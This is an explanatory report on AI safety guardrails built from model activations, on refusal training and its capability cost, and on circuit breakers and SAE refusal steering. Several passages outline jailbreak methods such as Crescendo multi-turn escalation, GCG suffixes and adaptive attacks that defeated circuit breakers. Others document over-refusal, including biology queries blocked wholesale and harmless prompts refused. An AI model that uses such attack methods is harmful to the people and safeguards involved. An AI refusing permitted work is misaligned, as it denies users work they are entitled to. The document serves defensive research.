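# Safety guardrails built from a language model's internal activations, and what they cost in capability

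## What a guardrail built on model internals is, and three ways it can cost capability

A language model guardrail is a mechanism that stops or changes the model's response to a harmful request. Developers already train chat models to refuse such requests, which can reduce the models' general ability (researchers call this loss the alignment tax). A guardrail supplements that training. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, give the usual reasons for adding one: retraining a model for each new danger is expensive, and what counts as an unsafe prompt differs between countries and organisations, so it helps to have a separate component that operators can adapt without changing the model.

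Many guardrails work on text alone. A second model, usually smaller, labels the prompt or the draft answer as safe or unsafe. Other guardrails use the guarded model's internals, meaning the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. The model computes these numbers anyway, so reading them takes very little extra computation. Altering them changes what the model writes.

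### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, the vector has 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers work on it in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. Each also has a feed-forward part, which works on one token's vector at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

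h(new) = h(old) + attention update + feed-forward update

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another by adding to it and reading from it. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Both kinds of internal guardrail depend on this. A detector at layer 15 can often still read information the model computed by layer 12, and a vector that an engineer adds at layer 12 reaches every later layer.

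An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, which together contain about 13 million numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs again to produce the next. A detector can therefore check a request before the model writes any of its answer, and keep checking as the answer grows.

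### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes an activation h and returns a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The term w·h multiplies each number in h by a matching weight and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and the sigmoid function converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives p = 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. To build a probe for harmful requests, an engineer runs the model on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, stores the activations at some layer, and fits w and b so that p is high for the harmful ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe has 4,097 fitted numbers, compared with eight billion in the model itself. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

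The operator still has to choose a threshold for p. A higher threshold lowers the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, but raises the false negative rate, the share of harmful inputs that it misses. Judging a detector therefore requires knowing both rates.

Steering uses a direction to push:

h' = h + αv

The vector v is a direction associated with some behaviour, and α sets the size and sign of the push along it. Later layers receive h' instead of h. A common way to compute v is Contrastive Activation Addition. For each prompt in a set, an engineer takes one answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and subtracts the second answer's activation from the first's. The average of these differences is v. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, built a refusal direction from 275 such pairs of answers, and directions for six other behaviours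 in the same way. Steering worked best around the middle layers of two Llama models and a Mistral model, and at later layers in Qwen2.5. The value of α is hard to interpret by itself because activation vectors are longer in some layers and models than in others, so Raj also reports the length of αv relative to that of a typical activation at the same layer.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation into parts that a person may be able to name. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder:

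f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The encoder turns h into a much longer list f, in which ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation, ĥ, as a weighted sum of the columns of W₂. These columns form a learned dictionary, and each one is an SAE feature. Training rewards the network for rebuilding h accurately and for using few features at a time. Using fewer features makes the approximation less accurate, so some error, h − ĥ, always remains. The benefit is that many features match a recognisable concept, and an engineer can see from f which ones are active on a given token.

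An SAE feature can serve as a detector or as a handle. To use it as a handle, an engineer clamps it, fixing its value at some number c whatever the encoder computed. If the engineer also adds the reconstruction error back in, the result is

h' = h + (c − f)d

where f is now the feature's own value and d its column in the dictionary. Clamping is then steering along d, with a strength that varies from token to token. If the engineer leaves the error out, the later layers receive ĥ, and the model loses whatever the dictionary failed to capture, even on tokens where the clamp changes nothing.

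### Reading activations and changing them

Probes and software that monitors SAE features read the residual stream without changing it. Each produces a number, which code outside the model uses to determine whether to refuse, send the request to a weaker model, or ask for a closer look. These guardrails can only interrupt an answer. Steering and clamping change the vector that the model's remaining layers receive, so they influence what the model writes.

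Both kinds can be post-hoc, which means that a developer adds them after training and leaves the guarded model's weights unchanged. The term excludes fine-tuning on refusals, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct edits to the weights. A post-hoc guardrail may still need training of its own. A developer has to fit a probe's w and b, and some steering methods learn a matrix that computes the push from the activation. A separate text classifier is also post-hoc, though it does not use the model's internals.

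A guardrail can change a model's behaviour even when the weights are frozen. Adding the same vector αv to every token's activations at one layer has exactly the same effect as adding a bias term to that layer, which is a small edit to the network. The operator can undo the edit by setting α to zero.

### Three costs

A guardrail can reduce capability by altering the model's computation on harmless inputs, but only if it changes activations. The vector v that raises refusals may overlap with directions the model uses for arithmetic or recall, and later layers process anything added along those directions as if the model had computed it.

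A guardrail can also block harmless requests. This happens when a probe mistakenly flags a request as harmful, or when steering towards refusal makes the model decline a request it would otherwise have answered.

Finally, a guardrail can add delay and expense. One probe on one layer adds about 4,096 multiplications per token to a model that already does billions. Text classifiers can need far more computing resources. Islam and Surdeanu note that several of the best known are language models, and that one of them, GuardReasoner, needs up to 78 GB of graphics memory. *Activation Monitoring* found that simple probes still compete with strong text classifiers on accuracy and on low false positive rates. The Decoder reports that when a safety filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flags a request and reroutes it to another model, the rerouted request still counts towards the customer's bill.

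Five names recur in the measurements:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects, the standard test of broad knowledge.
- GSM8K: grade-school word problems in arithmetic, each of which takes several steps.
- XSTest: 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous (how to kill a computer process, say), with 200 unsafe ones for contrast. It measures over-refusal.
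- WildGuard: an open classifier that labels prompts and responses as harmful or not, and responses as refusals or not. Its dataset, WildGuardMix, supplies labelled prompts for testing other guardrails.
- WildChat: about a million real conversations between users and ChatGPT, useful as a sample of ordinary traffic on which to count false alarms.

A good score on one capability test does not guarantee a good score on another. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the estimated loss on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests within 3 percentage points, then ran tests that had not been used to choose those strengths. On one of them, GSM8K, accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. This figure is rough because Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions, so each question accounts for 1.6 points, and the fall was distinguishable from statistical noise in just 14 of 56 conditions. Refusal was also only one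 of the seven behaviours studied. Still, a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that a steered model reasons as well as before.

The same experiments give some reason to doubt the benefit of steering. When the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers, steering towards refusal did not make them refuse more. A judge model's average refusal score was 2.62 out of 4 without steering and 2.51 with it.

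### A ceiling on what a read-only guardrail can cost

For a guardrail that only reads, the damage to a benchmark score has a limit that anyone can work out in advance. Suppose it flags a share q of the benchmark's prompts. On every other prompt the model runs exactly as it would have run alone, so its answers, and its score on them, stay the same. On a flagged prompt the worst outcome is that a right answer turns into no answer. Hence

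loss = q × (accuracy on flagged prompts without the guardrail − accuracy on them with it) ≤ q

If a guardrail flags 20 questions on a 1,000-question test, the score can fall by at most 2 percentage points. It falls by less if the model would have got some of the 20 wrong, or if a fallback model answers some of them correctly. For example, if the original model would have got 15 of the 20 right and the fallback gets 10 right, the score falls by half a percentage point.

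Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers, so comparing the two comes close to a natural experiment on how the classifiers affect capability. The classifier against cyber misuse starts with a probe on the model's activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the two models score about the same where the classifiers do not fire, as expected from their shared weights. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the independent tester Vals AI, scores a later version in two ways, first letting weaker Claude models take over flagged tasks and then counting every such task as a failure. Both scores are for the guarded system, so the difference between them does not measure the guardrail's full effect on capability, but here too only flagged tasks can change the score.

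| Test | Tasks flagged | Score with fallback answers | Score with flagged tasks as failures | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 (8.6%) | 85.02% | 79.03% | 5.99 |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 (74.4%) | 22.90% | 10.69% | 12.21 |

On SRE Bench, the score falls by much less than the limit because most of the flagged tasks had already failed. On a hard benchmark where the score is already low, a guardrail can interrupt three tasks in four and lower the score only slightly.

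The limit applies per task, and a long task gives a detector many chances to fire. If a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of messages and an agent needs 200 messages to finish a task, about 9.5% of tasks would have at least one false alarm, assuming errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower that share, but the per-message rate would still understate how often long tasks have a false alarm.

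Constant steering has no comparable limit. It applies the push αv on every prompt, so every answer may change, and the only way to find out how many got worse is to measure. The limit applies again if a steering method leaves most inputs unchanged, with q now the share of inputs it changes.

### When harm is rare, most flags are mistakes

When harmful requests are rare, even a detector with a false positive rate of 0.05% can flag more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector catches 90% of the harmful ones. It flags 90 harmful requests and about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 85% of its roughly 590 flags are mistaken.

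| Harmful requests per million | FPR | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Share of flags mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 85% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 90 | 50 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 9,000 | 495 | 5% |

Catching all 100 harmful requests would barely help, because 500 of the 600 flags would still be wrong. Lowering the FPR helps a great deal, and so does adding a second check. Only 590 requests in a million reach the second check, so it can be slow and use a lot of compute. This is why a cascade screens every request with a detector that uses little compute and passes on only the doubtful cases.

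The 500 innocent requests flagged by mistake in the table are only 0.05% of the million requests, too few to show up on any benchmark, but they are five in six of the flagged requests. An engineer who looks at all requests and a reviewer who looks only at flagged ones can therefore describe the same guardrail very differently.

### Who gets the mistakes

A detector's mistakes are concentrated in work related to what it detects. A detector for biological weapons wrongly flags biology requests, and one for hacking wrongly flags security work. If all 500 mistaken flags fall on the 2,000 requests sent by microbiologists, a quarter of their requests fail, but the overall loss is still only 0.05%. The overall loss is an average of each group's loss, weighted by its share of the traffic, so a small group can lose nearly everything with little effect on the average.

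Fable 5 was an example of this in June 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, repeats Anthropic's statement that fewer than 5% of sessions on average trigger a fallback to the weaker model. On its own index, the firm found fallbacks in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. The rate was far higher for biologists because Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company judged the possible harm catastrophic and did not want to hold the model back from everyone else. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but Anthropic wrote that the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company has described an activation probe only for its cyber safeguard, and the biology classifiers may work differently. But with any detector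 that leaves the model's own computation unchanged, how much capability users lose depends on how often their queries trigger it.

Composite scores showed little of this. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports how Fable 5's scores changed when flagged questions were counted as failures. Its score on the Vals Index, a composite of economically useful tasks, fell from 75.14% to 74.92%, while its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* found the same pattern within MMLU. The filter blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. This test is an illustration at best, because it is anonymous and used only 15 questions per subject, but its results agree with what Anthropic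 said about the launch.

Security staff are in a similar position. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cyber requests and accepted that the classifiers would keep blocking some benign or borderline uses. A general benchmark with few security tasks would show almost none of this blocking, so the false positive rate needs to be measured on requests from people whose ordinary work resembles misuse.

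## Safety trained into the weights: supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and the alignment tax

After pretraining, a language model has learned only to continue text, so it may respond to a harmful question by answering it or by adding similar questions. Developers then train it further, usually in two steps, to make it an assistant that refuses such questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to respond to instructions, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches it which responses people prefer. Both steps change the model's weights, so they can also change answers unrelated to safety.

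### How training produces a refusal

For SFT, people or other models write example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Training then adjusts the weights θ so that each written answer y becomes more probable given its prompt x. It does this by reducing the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to token t of the written answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the model gives the opening token of a refusal a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds only 0.1. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained in this way, used about 13,000 examples, and modern systems often use millions.

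RLHF starts from comparisons. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the better answer a higher score r. Its loss is −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse)). If the raters prefer refusals of harmful requests, refusals score well. The language model then writes its own answers, and training adjusts its weights to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

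where π₀ is the model as SFT left it. The second term is a penalty for drifting from that starting point. If the new model gives an answer ten times the probability that the old one gave it, the logarithm is 2.3, and with InstructGPT's β of 0.02 the penalty is 0.046. Without any penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

### Why a safety update changes other behaviour

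The same weights handle every prompt. Let g be the gradient of the safety loss, a list of slopes showing how the loss changes with each weight. One training step moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg, where η is a small step size. The loss on some other task, say arithmetic, becomes approximately

L_task(θ − ηg) ≈ L_task(θ) − η (g · g_task)

where g_task is the gradient of the arithmetic loss. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and arithmetic gets worse. If they are perpendicular, a small step leaves arithmetic alone. Arithmetic can even improve, if the gradients agree. But SFT on refusals has no term for arithmetic, so nothing pushes back when the product is negative.

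The drift penalty in RLHF only partly protects a model's existing abilities, because it compares the new model with the old one only on the prompts used in training. A model trained on English requests can stay close to the original on those requests while its French gets worse.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the alignment tax as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. The result depends on which model is used as the baseline. That paper uses the pretrained model, so all later training counts towards the tax, whereas *SAVeR²* (2026) isolates the effect of safety training by starting from a finished reasoning model.

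### What RLHF cost InstructGPT

The best known early measurement comes from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, compared GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with versions of it that they had put through SFT and RLHF. On several public benchmarks the trained model did worse:

| Benchmark (worked examples in the prompt) | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
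|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading comprehension with arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

The last column shows their remedy. During RLHF they also trained the model on ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data, by adding this term to the objective:

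γ × average of log π(text), with γ = 27.8

The gradient of the extra term opposes any step towards higher reward that makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Adding the term roughly doubled the time RLHF took, though the whole RLHF run still needed only about 1.6% of the computation spent on pretraining GPT-3. Human raters liked the resulting answers about as much as before. Strengthening the drift penalty instead did not work as well. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 100 times its usual value in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the scores still did not recover.

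Adding the pretraining text also recovered only part of the lost performance. With no worked examples in the prompt, plain RLHF lowered the DROP score from 27.5 to 13.1, and adding the pretraining text raised it only to 15.2.

InstructGPT, though, is indirect evidence of how much capability a model loses when it learns to refuse. Its raters put helpfulness first during training, and the model followed harmful instructions in most cases. Its scores reflect the capability lost when RLHF teaches a model to follow instructions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues later found similar losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the weights from before and after training.

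### What refusals cost a reasoning model

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested refusal training on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Their main model, s1.1-32B, is Qwen-32B-instruct with extra training on worked solutions. They fine-tuned all its weights separately on two sets of 1,000 safety examples, going through each set five times.

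Huang and colleagues built DirectRefusal, a dataset that pairs every harmful question with the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, an existing dataset, refusals follow lengthy reasoning about the request. They then measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA). To measure safety, they gave each model 1,000 unseen harmful prompts and calculated the share of answers that a moderation model classified as harmful.

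| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had more than tripled the share of harmful answers. DirectRefusal removed nearly all of them but lowered average accuracy by 31 points, which left the model worse at reasoning than before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7 points but left the model giving more harmful answers than the original Qwen model.

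Two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen base followed roughly the same pattern on GPQA. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 15 points with DirectRefusal but only 1 with SafeChain. Another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, so Huang and colleagues suspect that safety examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing. But SafeChain also reduced the share of harmful answers only modestly, from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost 8 points with SafeChain, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

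Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this sequence of training is stronger than their experiment supports. The safety examples were all refusals, with no ordinary problems mixed in as InstructGPT had mixed in pretraining text. DirectRefusal's 1,000 examples also taught the model to stop thinking after one sentence. A model that did this on a mathematics exam would do badly even if it had forgotten no mathematics, and accuracy scores cannot distinguish the two causes. Huang and colleagues also caution that their results, which come from SFT alone, may not hold for reinforcement learning.

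### How much of the tax is avoidable

The two safety sets differ both in how safe they made the model and in how much they reduced its reasoning ability, so neither is clearly better. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes fixing a safety target first, then measuring how much capability the model loses when each training method reaches it. Training and activation guardrails also need to be compared at equal levels of safety, since a guardrail that blocks half as much as a trained model may preserve more capability simply because it blocks less.

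*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes part of the alignment tax to training on answers that the model did not write. SFT trains the model to imitate every token of these answers, including the many that are irrelevant to safety. The paper instead has the model write its own answers, and a teacher with additional safety instructions in its prompt corrects them, mainly at the tokens relevant to safety. It reports a better balance of safety and reasoning than SFT achieves.

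Other methods change the safety gradient g before each step, removing the part that would interfere with general ability so that g · g_task is close to zero, where g_task is the gradient for general ability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* does this with a loss on reference data that stands in for general ability. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a similar constraint to reinforcement learning and gives a proof that the model keeps its core capabilities. Such a proof does not replace broad testing, because the approximation behind projection holds for small steps and reference data can protect only the abilities it represents.

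The simplest remedy is to make a smaller change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction to add to it. At rank one, the correction consists of two vectors, a and b, and the layer computes

W′h = Wh + b(a · h)

A rank-one LoRA update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains 8,192 numbers, while full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that SFT on refusals with LoRA made reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to the original. This held across several model sizes and four benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, and rank one was enough for the best trade-off between safety and reasoning.

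The formula also shows that such training is similar to steering. The vector a measures something in the activation, and the layer adds a multiple of b proportional to that measurement. Updates to the middle layers worked best, and Raj found that steering also worked best there in most of the models he tested.

Surveys disagree about whether safety training inevitably reduces capability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the studies measure different things and do not justify assuming the loss is unavoidable. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), small amounts of safety data can improve refusals with little loss on standard benchmarks, but too much makes models refuse safe prompts that resemble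 unsafe ones. Developers can also start earlier by adding synthetic documents to the pretraining data, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports has a marginal effect on general capabilities.

Comparisons between finished models weakly support the same conclusion. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), researchers at Huawei tested 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. A model can evidently be strong at both reasoning and safety. But the models differ in size, data and developer, so the ranking cannot show how much capability any one of them lost through safety training.

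A small average loss can also hide a large loss on one model or benchmark. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tests an adapter that lets an operator turn alignment up or down, and describes the fall in reasoning as slight. That is fair for Llama 3.1 8B, where raising the setting from 0 to 2 barely changed MMLU and lowered GSM8K from 57.0% to 54.7%. But for Qwen2.5 7B, the same change lowered MMLU by 2 points and GSM8K by almost 17, from 82.2% to 65.5%. Raj's steered models had the same weakness.

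The size of the alignment tax thus depends heavily on the training method. Almost any guardrail would preserve reasoning better than DirectRefusal did, so a fair comparison needs a model trained more carefully, for example with LoRA or with ordinary data mixed in.

### Circuit breakers, between training and steering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained a model's weights but defined the goal in terms of its activations. The idea was to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful text, whatever prompt produced them. The training uses one set of harmful texts and another of ordinary conversations and correct refusals, with two losses:

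rerouting loss = ReLU( cos(h_old, h_new) ) on harmful text

retain loss = ‖h_old − h_new‖ on everything else

Here h_old is the original model's activation and h_new is the trained model's activation for the same text. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Reducing the rerouting loss turns h_new away from h_old until the two are perpendicular, where the ReLU makes the loss zero and training stops turning h_new any further. The later layers then cannot use h_new to continue the harmful answer, and the output often becomes incoherent. The retain loss keeps all other activations unchanged.

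Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA adapters in the layers up to 20. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU. The adapters change the weights that process every token, so the method is a form of training rather than a post-hoc guardrail, even though its loss function looks like a description of steering.

It lowered benchmark scores very little. Llama 3 8B's average over six tests fell from 68.8 to 68.3, and Mistral 7B's stayed at 65.4. Llama's GSM8K score held steady and Mistral's rose by a point. The largest drop on any single test was about 2 points, on HellaSwag. A Mistral model given conventional adversarial training averaged only 61.2.

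The effect on refusals was more noticeable. On 500 harmless requests from WildChat, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, or 20 more refusals. XSTest would not have been a fair test because its prompts were part of the training data.

Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same data and set their thresholds to produce about as many false alarms as the circuit breakers. Whenever a probe flagged a token, the system replaced the answer with a refusal. The comparison covers five settings, one of them without any attack:

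| | Original | Linear probe | Small neural-network probe | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B: harmless requests refused | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3 8B: harmful requests answered | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| Mistral 7B: harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Mistral 7B: harmful requests answered | 80.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% |

The probes provided most of the benefit without changing the model's computation, but their test was easier because none of the attackers knew about them or tried to evade them.

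Later work has undercut the claims that circuit breakers are robust. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) showed that modest changes to one kind of attack in the original evaluation defeated the method. That attack requires access to the model's internals, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks which adapt to the defence also bypassed circuit breakers easily, and argues that tests on a fixed list of attacks cannot establish robustness. The original measurement of a small capability loss still stands, but the method protected the model less than the original figures suggest.

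### What a trained refusal can do that a filter cannot

A model trained for safety can give an answer between refusal and full help, whereas a probe can only get a request blocked or rerouted. If a user asks about a dangerous combination of medicines, the model can explain the risk and what to do in an emergency without helping anyone cause harm. It can also take into account that the user mentioned being a nurse three messages earlier.

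*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gives credit for help, including indirect help such as suggesting a safer alternative. The model learns to judge what its answer would enable, whereas older refusal training taught models to judge what the user seemed to want. OpenAI found that GPT-5 was safer than its earlier model o3 on dual-use questions (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and substantially more helpful, and that its remaining failures were less severe. The two models differ in many other respects, but OpenAI reports similar results from controlled experiments.

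Deliberative alignment trains a reasoning model to identify the safety rules that apply to a request and reason about them before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that putting the full rules into every prompt instead slows the model down, and that the model may overlook the relevant rule.

Trained refusals are also part of the model's weights, so developers have no second component to run, monitor or refit, as they would with a probe or a separately trained text classifier. Later fine-tuning can weaken these refusals, however.

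Training may not remain the only way to get graded answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes steering that preserves the model's decision to refuse but shifts the wording towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

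## Amplifying a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests without changing its weights. Phi-3 Mini is a small open model from Microsoft that had already been through extensive safety training. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, found an SAE feature linked to refusal and held it at a high value while the model ran. The model then refused many more harmful requests, but it also refused many more harmless ones and became much worse at general knowledge and arithmetic. The researchers measured all three effects on one model at several steering strengths, so their study is the clearest evidence on the side effects of always-on feature steering.

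### Finding the feature

The SAE works on the residual stream after Phi-3 Mini's sixth layer. Its dictionary has 24,576 features, eight for each of the 3,072 numbers in an activation. It is a top-k SAE, so it keeps the k largest entries of the feature list f and sets the rest to zero. Here k is 32, so each activation is described by 32 features. O'Brien and colleagues trained the SAE on two billion tokens, mostly general web text with some chat logs and jailbreak prompts, which took about a week on one GPU. They trained SAEs at six layers and chose layer six because its SAE had by far the lowest training loss.

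To look for refusal features, O'Brien and colleagues gave the model a single request, "Write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail", and recorded which features were active while it refused. They found 52 that were active on at least two tokens. They then clamped each one to 12 in turn and ran the model on a sample of 250 WildGuard prompts. Only eight features raised refusals of harmful prompts by more than 5 percentage points. Feature 22373 raised them the most, from 58% to 97%, and the researchers used it for their main experiments. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 6% to 65%.

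O'Brien and colleagues clamped feature 22373 to a constant c on every token and added the reconstruction error back in. This moved each activation by (c − f)d, where d is the feature's direction and f is its value before clamping. Only 32 of the 24,576 features are active on any token, so f is usually zero and the activation moves by cd. Clamping the feature is therefore close to adding the same vector to the activation at every token of every prompt.

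### More refusals, lower scores

O'Brien and colleagues compared the clamp with two other ways of making the model more cautious. One was a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which told the model to be responsible and avoid harmful content. The other was attention steering, which makes some of the model's attention heads put more weight on that instruction. TruthfulQA, in the table below, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

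| | Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 55.2% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 71.5% | 56.3% | 63.8% | 69.1% |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
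| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 45.6% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

At a clamp of 10, the model refused 32 more of every 100 harmful WildGuard prompts, but also 35 more of every 100 harmless ones. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful prompts by only another 5 points, while refusals of harmless prompts rose by another 28 points and scores fell by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. Ordinary users would probably meet mistaken refusals less often than the WildGuard results suggest, because some of its harmless prompts imitate jailbreaks, with role play and hypothetical scenarios. This does not explain the losses on MMLU and GSM8K.

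The system prompt reduced capability much less than clamping did. MMLU fell by less than a point and GSM8K rose by one point, but refusals of harmful prompts rose by only 11 points. The model also refused more than half of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a higher share than at either clamp value.

These results also help explain why Raj found that steering towards refusal did not make models refuse more when they wrote freely. Raj only used steering strengths that lowered multiple-choice test scores by at most about 3 points. Clamping the feature at 10 lowered Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score by 10 points, so his limit would have ruled it out.

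### Longer conversations and automated attacks

A model that refuses a direct request may still give in over several turns. Crescendo is an attack that exploits this. A second model, here GPT-4o, opens with innocent questions and works towards a harmful one over at most ten turns, backing up whenever the target refuses. O'Brien and colleagues ran about 100 conversations for each of five goals and counted how often the attack succeeded:

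| Goal | No steering | System prompt | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a Molotov cocktail | 87.6% | 96.6% | 76.2% | 45.5% |
| Misinformation about vaccines | 21.9% | 7.1% | 17.8% | 17.2% |
| Blaming women for the gender pay gap | 23.7% | 28.6% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Instructions for malware | 79.8% | 7.8% | 41.4% | 40.4% |
| A white supremacist manifesto | 66.7% | 6.7% | 50.9% | 42.6% |
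| Average | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |

On average, the system prompt did better than either clamp, with almost no loss of capability. However, the Crescendo measurement is unreliable. An appendix reports results for what appears to be the same system prompt. Its refusal rates on WildGuard and XSTest are identical, but Crescendo succeeds 71.2% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues take the discrepancy as a sign of how hard it is to use a language model as the judge. If the same set-up can score both 29% and 71%, the 23-point improvement from steering is weak evidence too.

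Steering reduced capability far less when it was used against GCG, an automated attack. GCG uses a model's gradients to find a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the answer begin with "Sure". Clamping feature 22373 and a second refusal feature, 20528, to just 4 cut the attack's success rate from 53.8% to 13.0%. The MMLU score fell by 3 points and the GSM8K score did not fall. But the researchers had optimised the attack strings against the unsteered model, so an attacker who knew about the clamp might do better.

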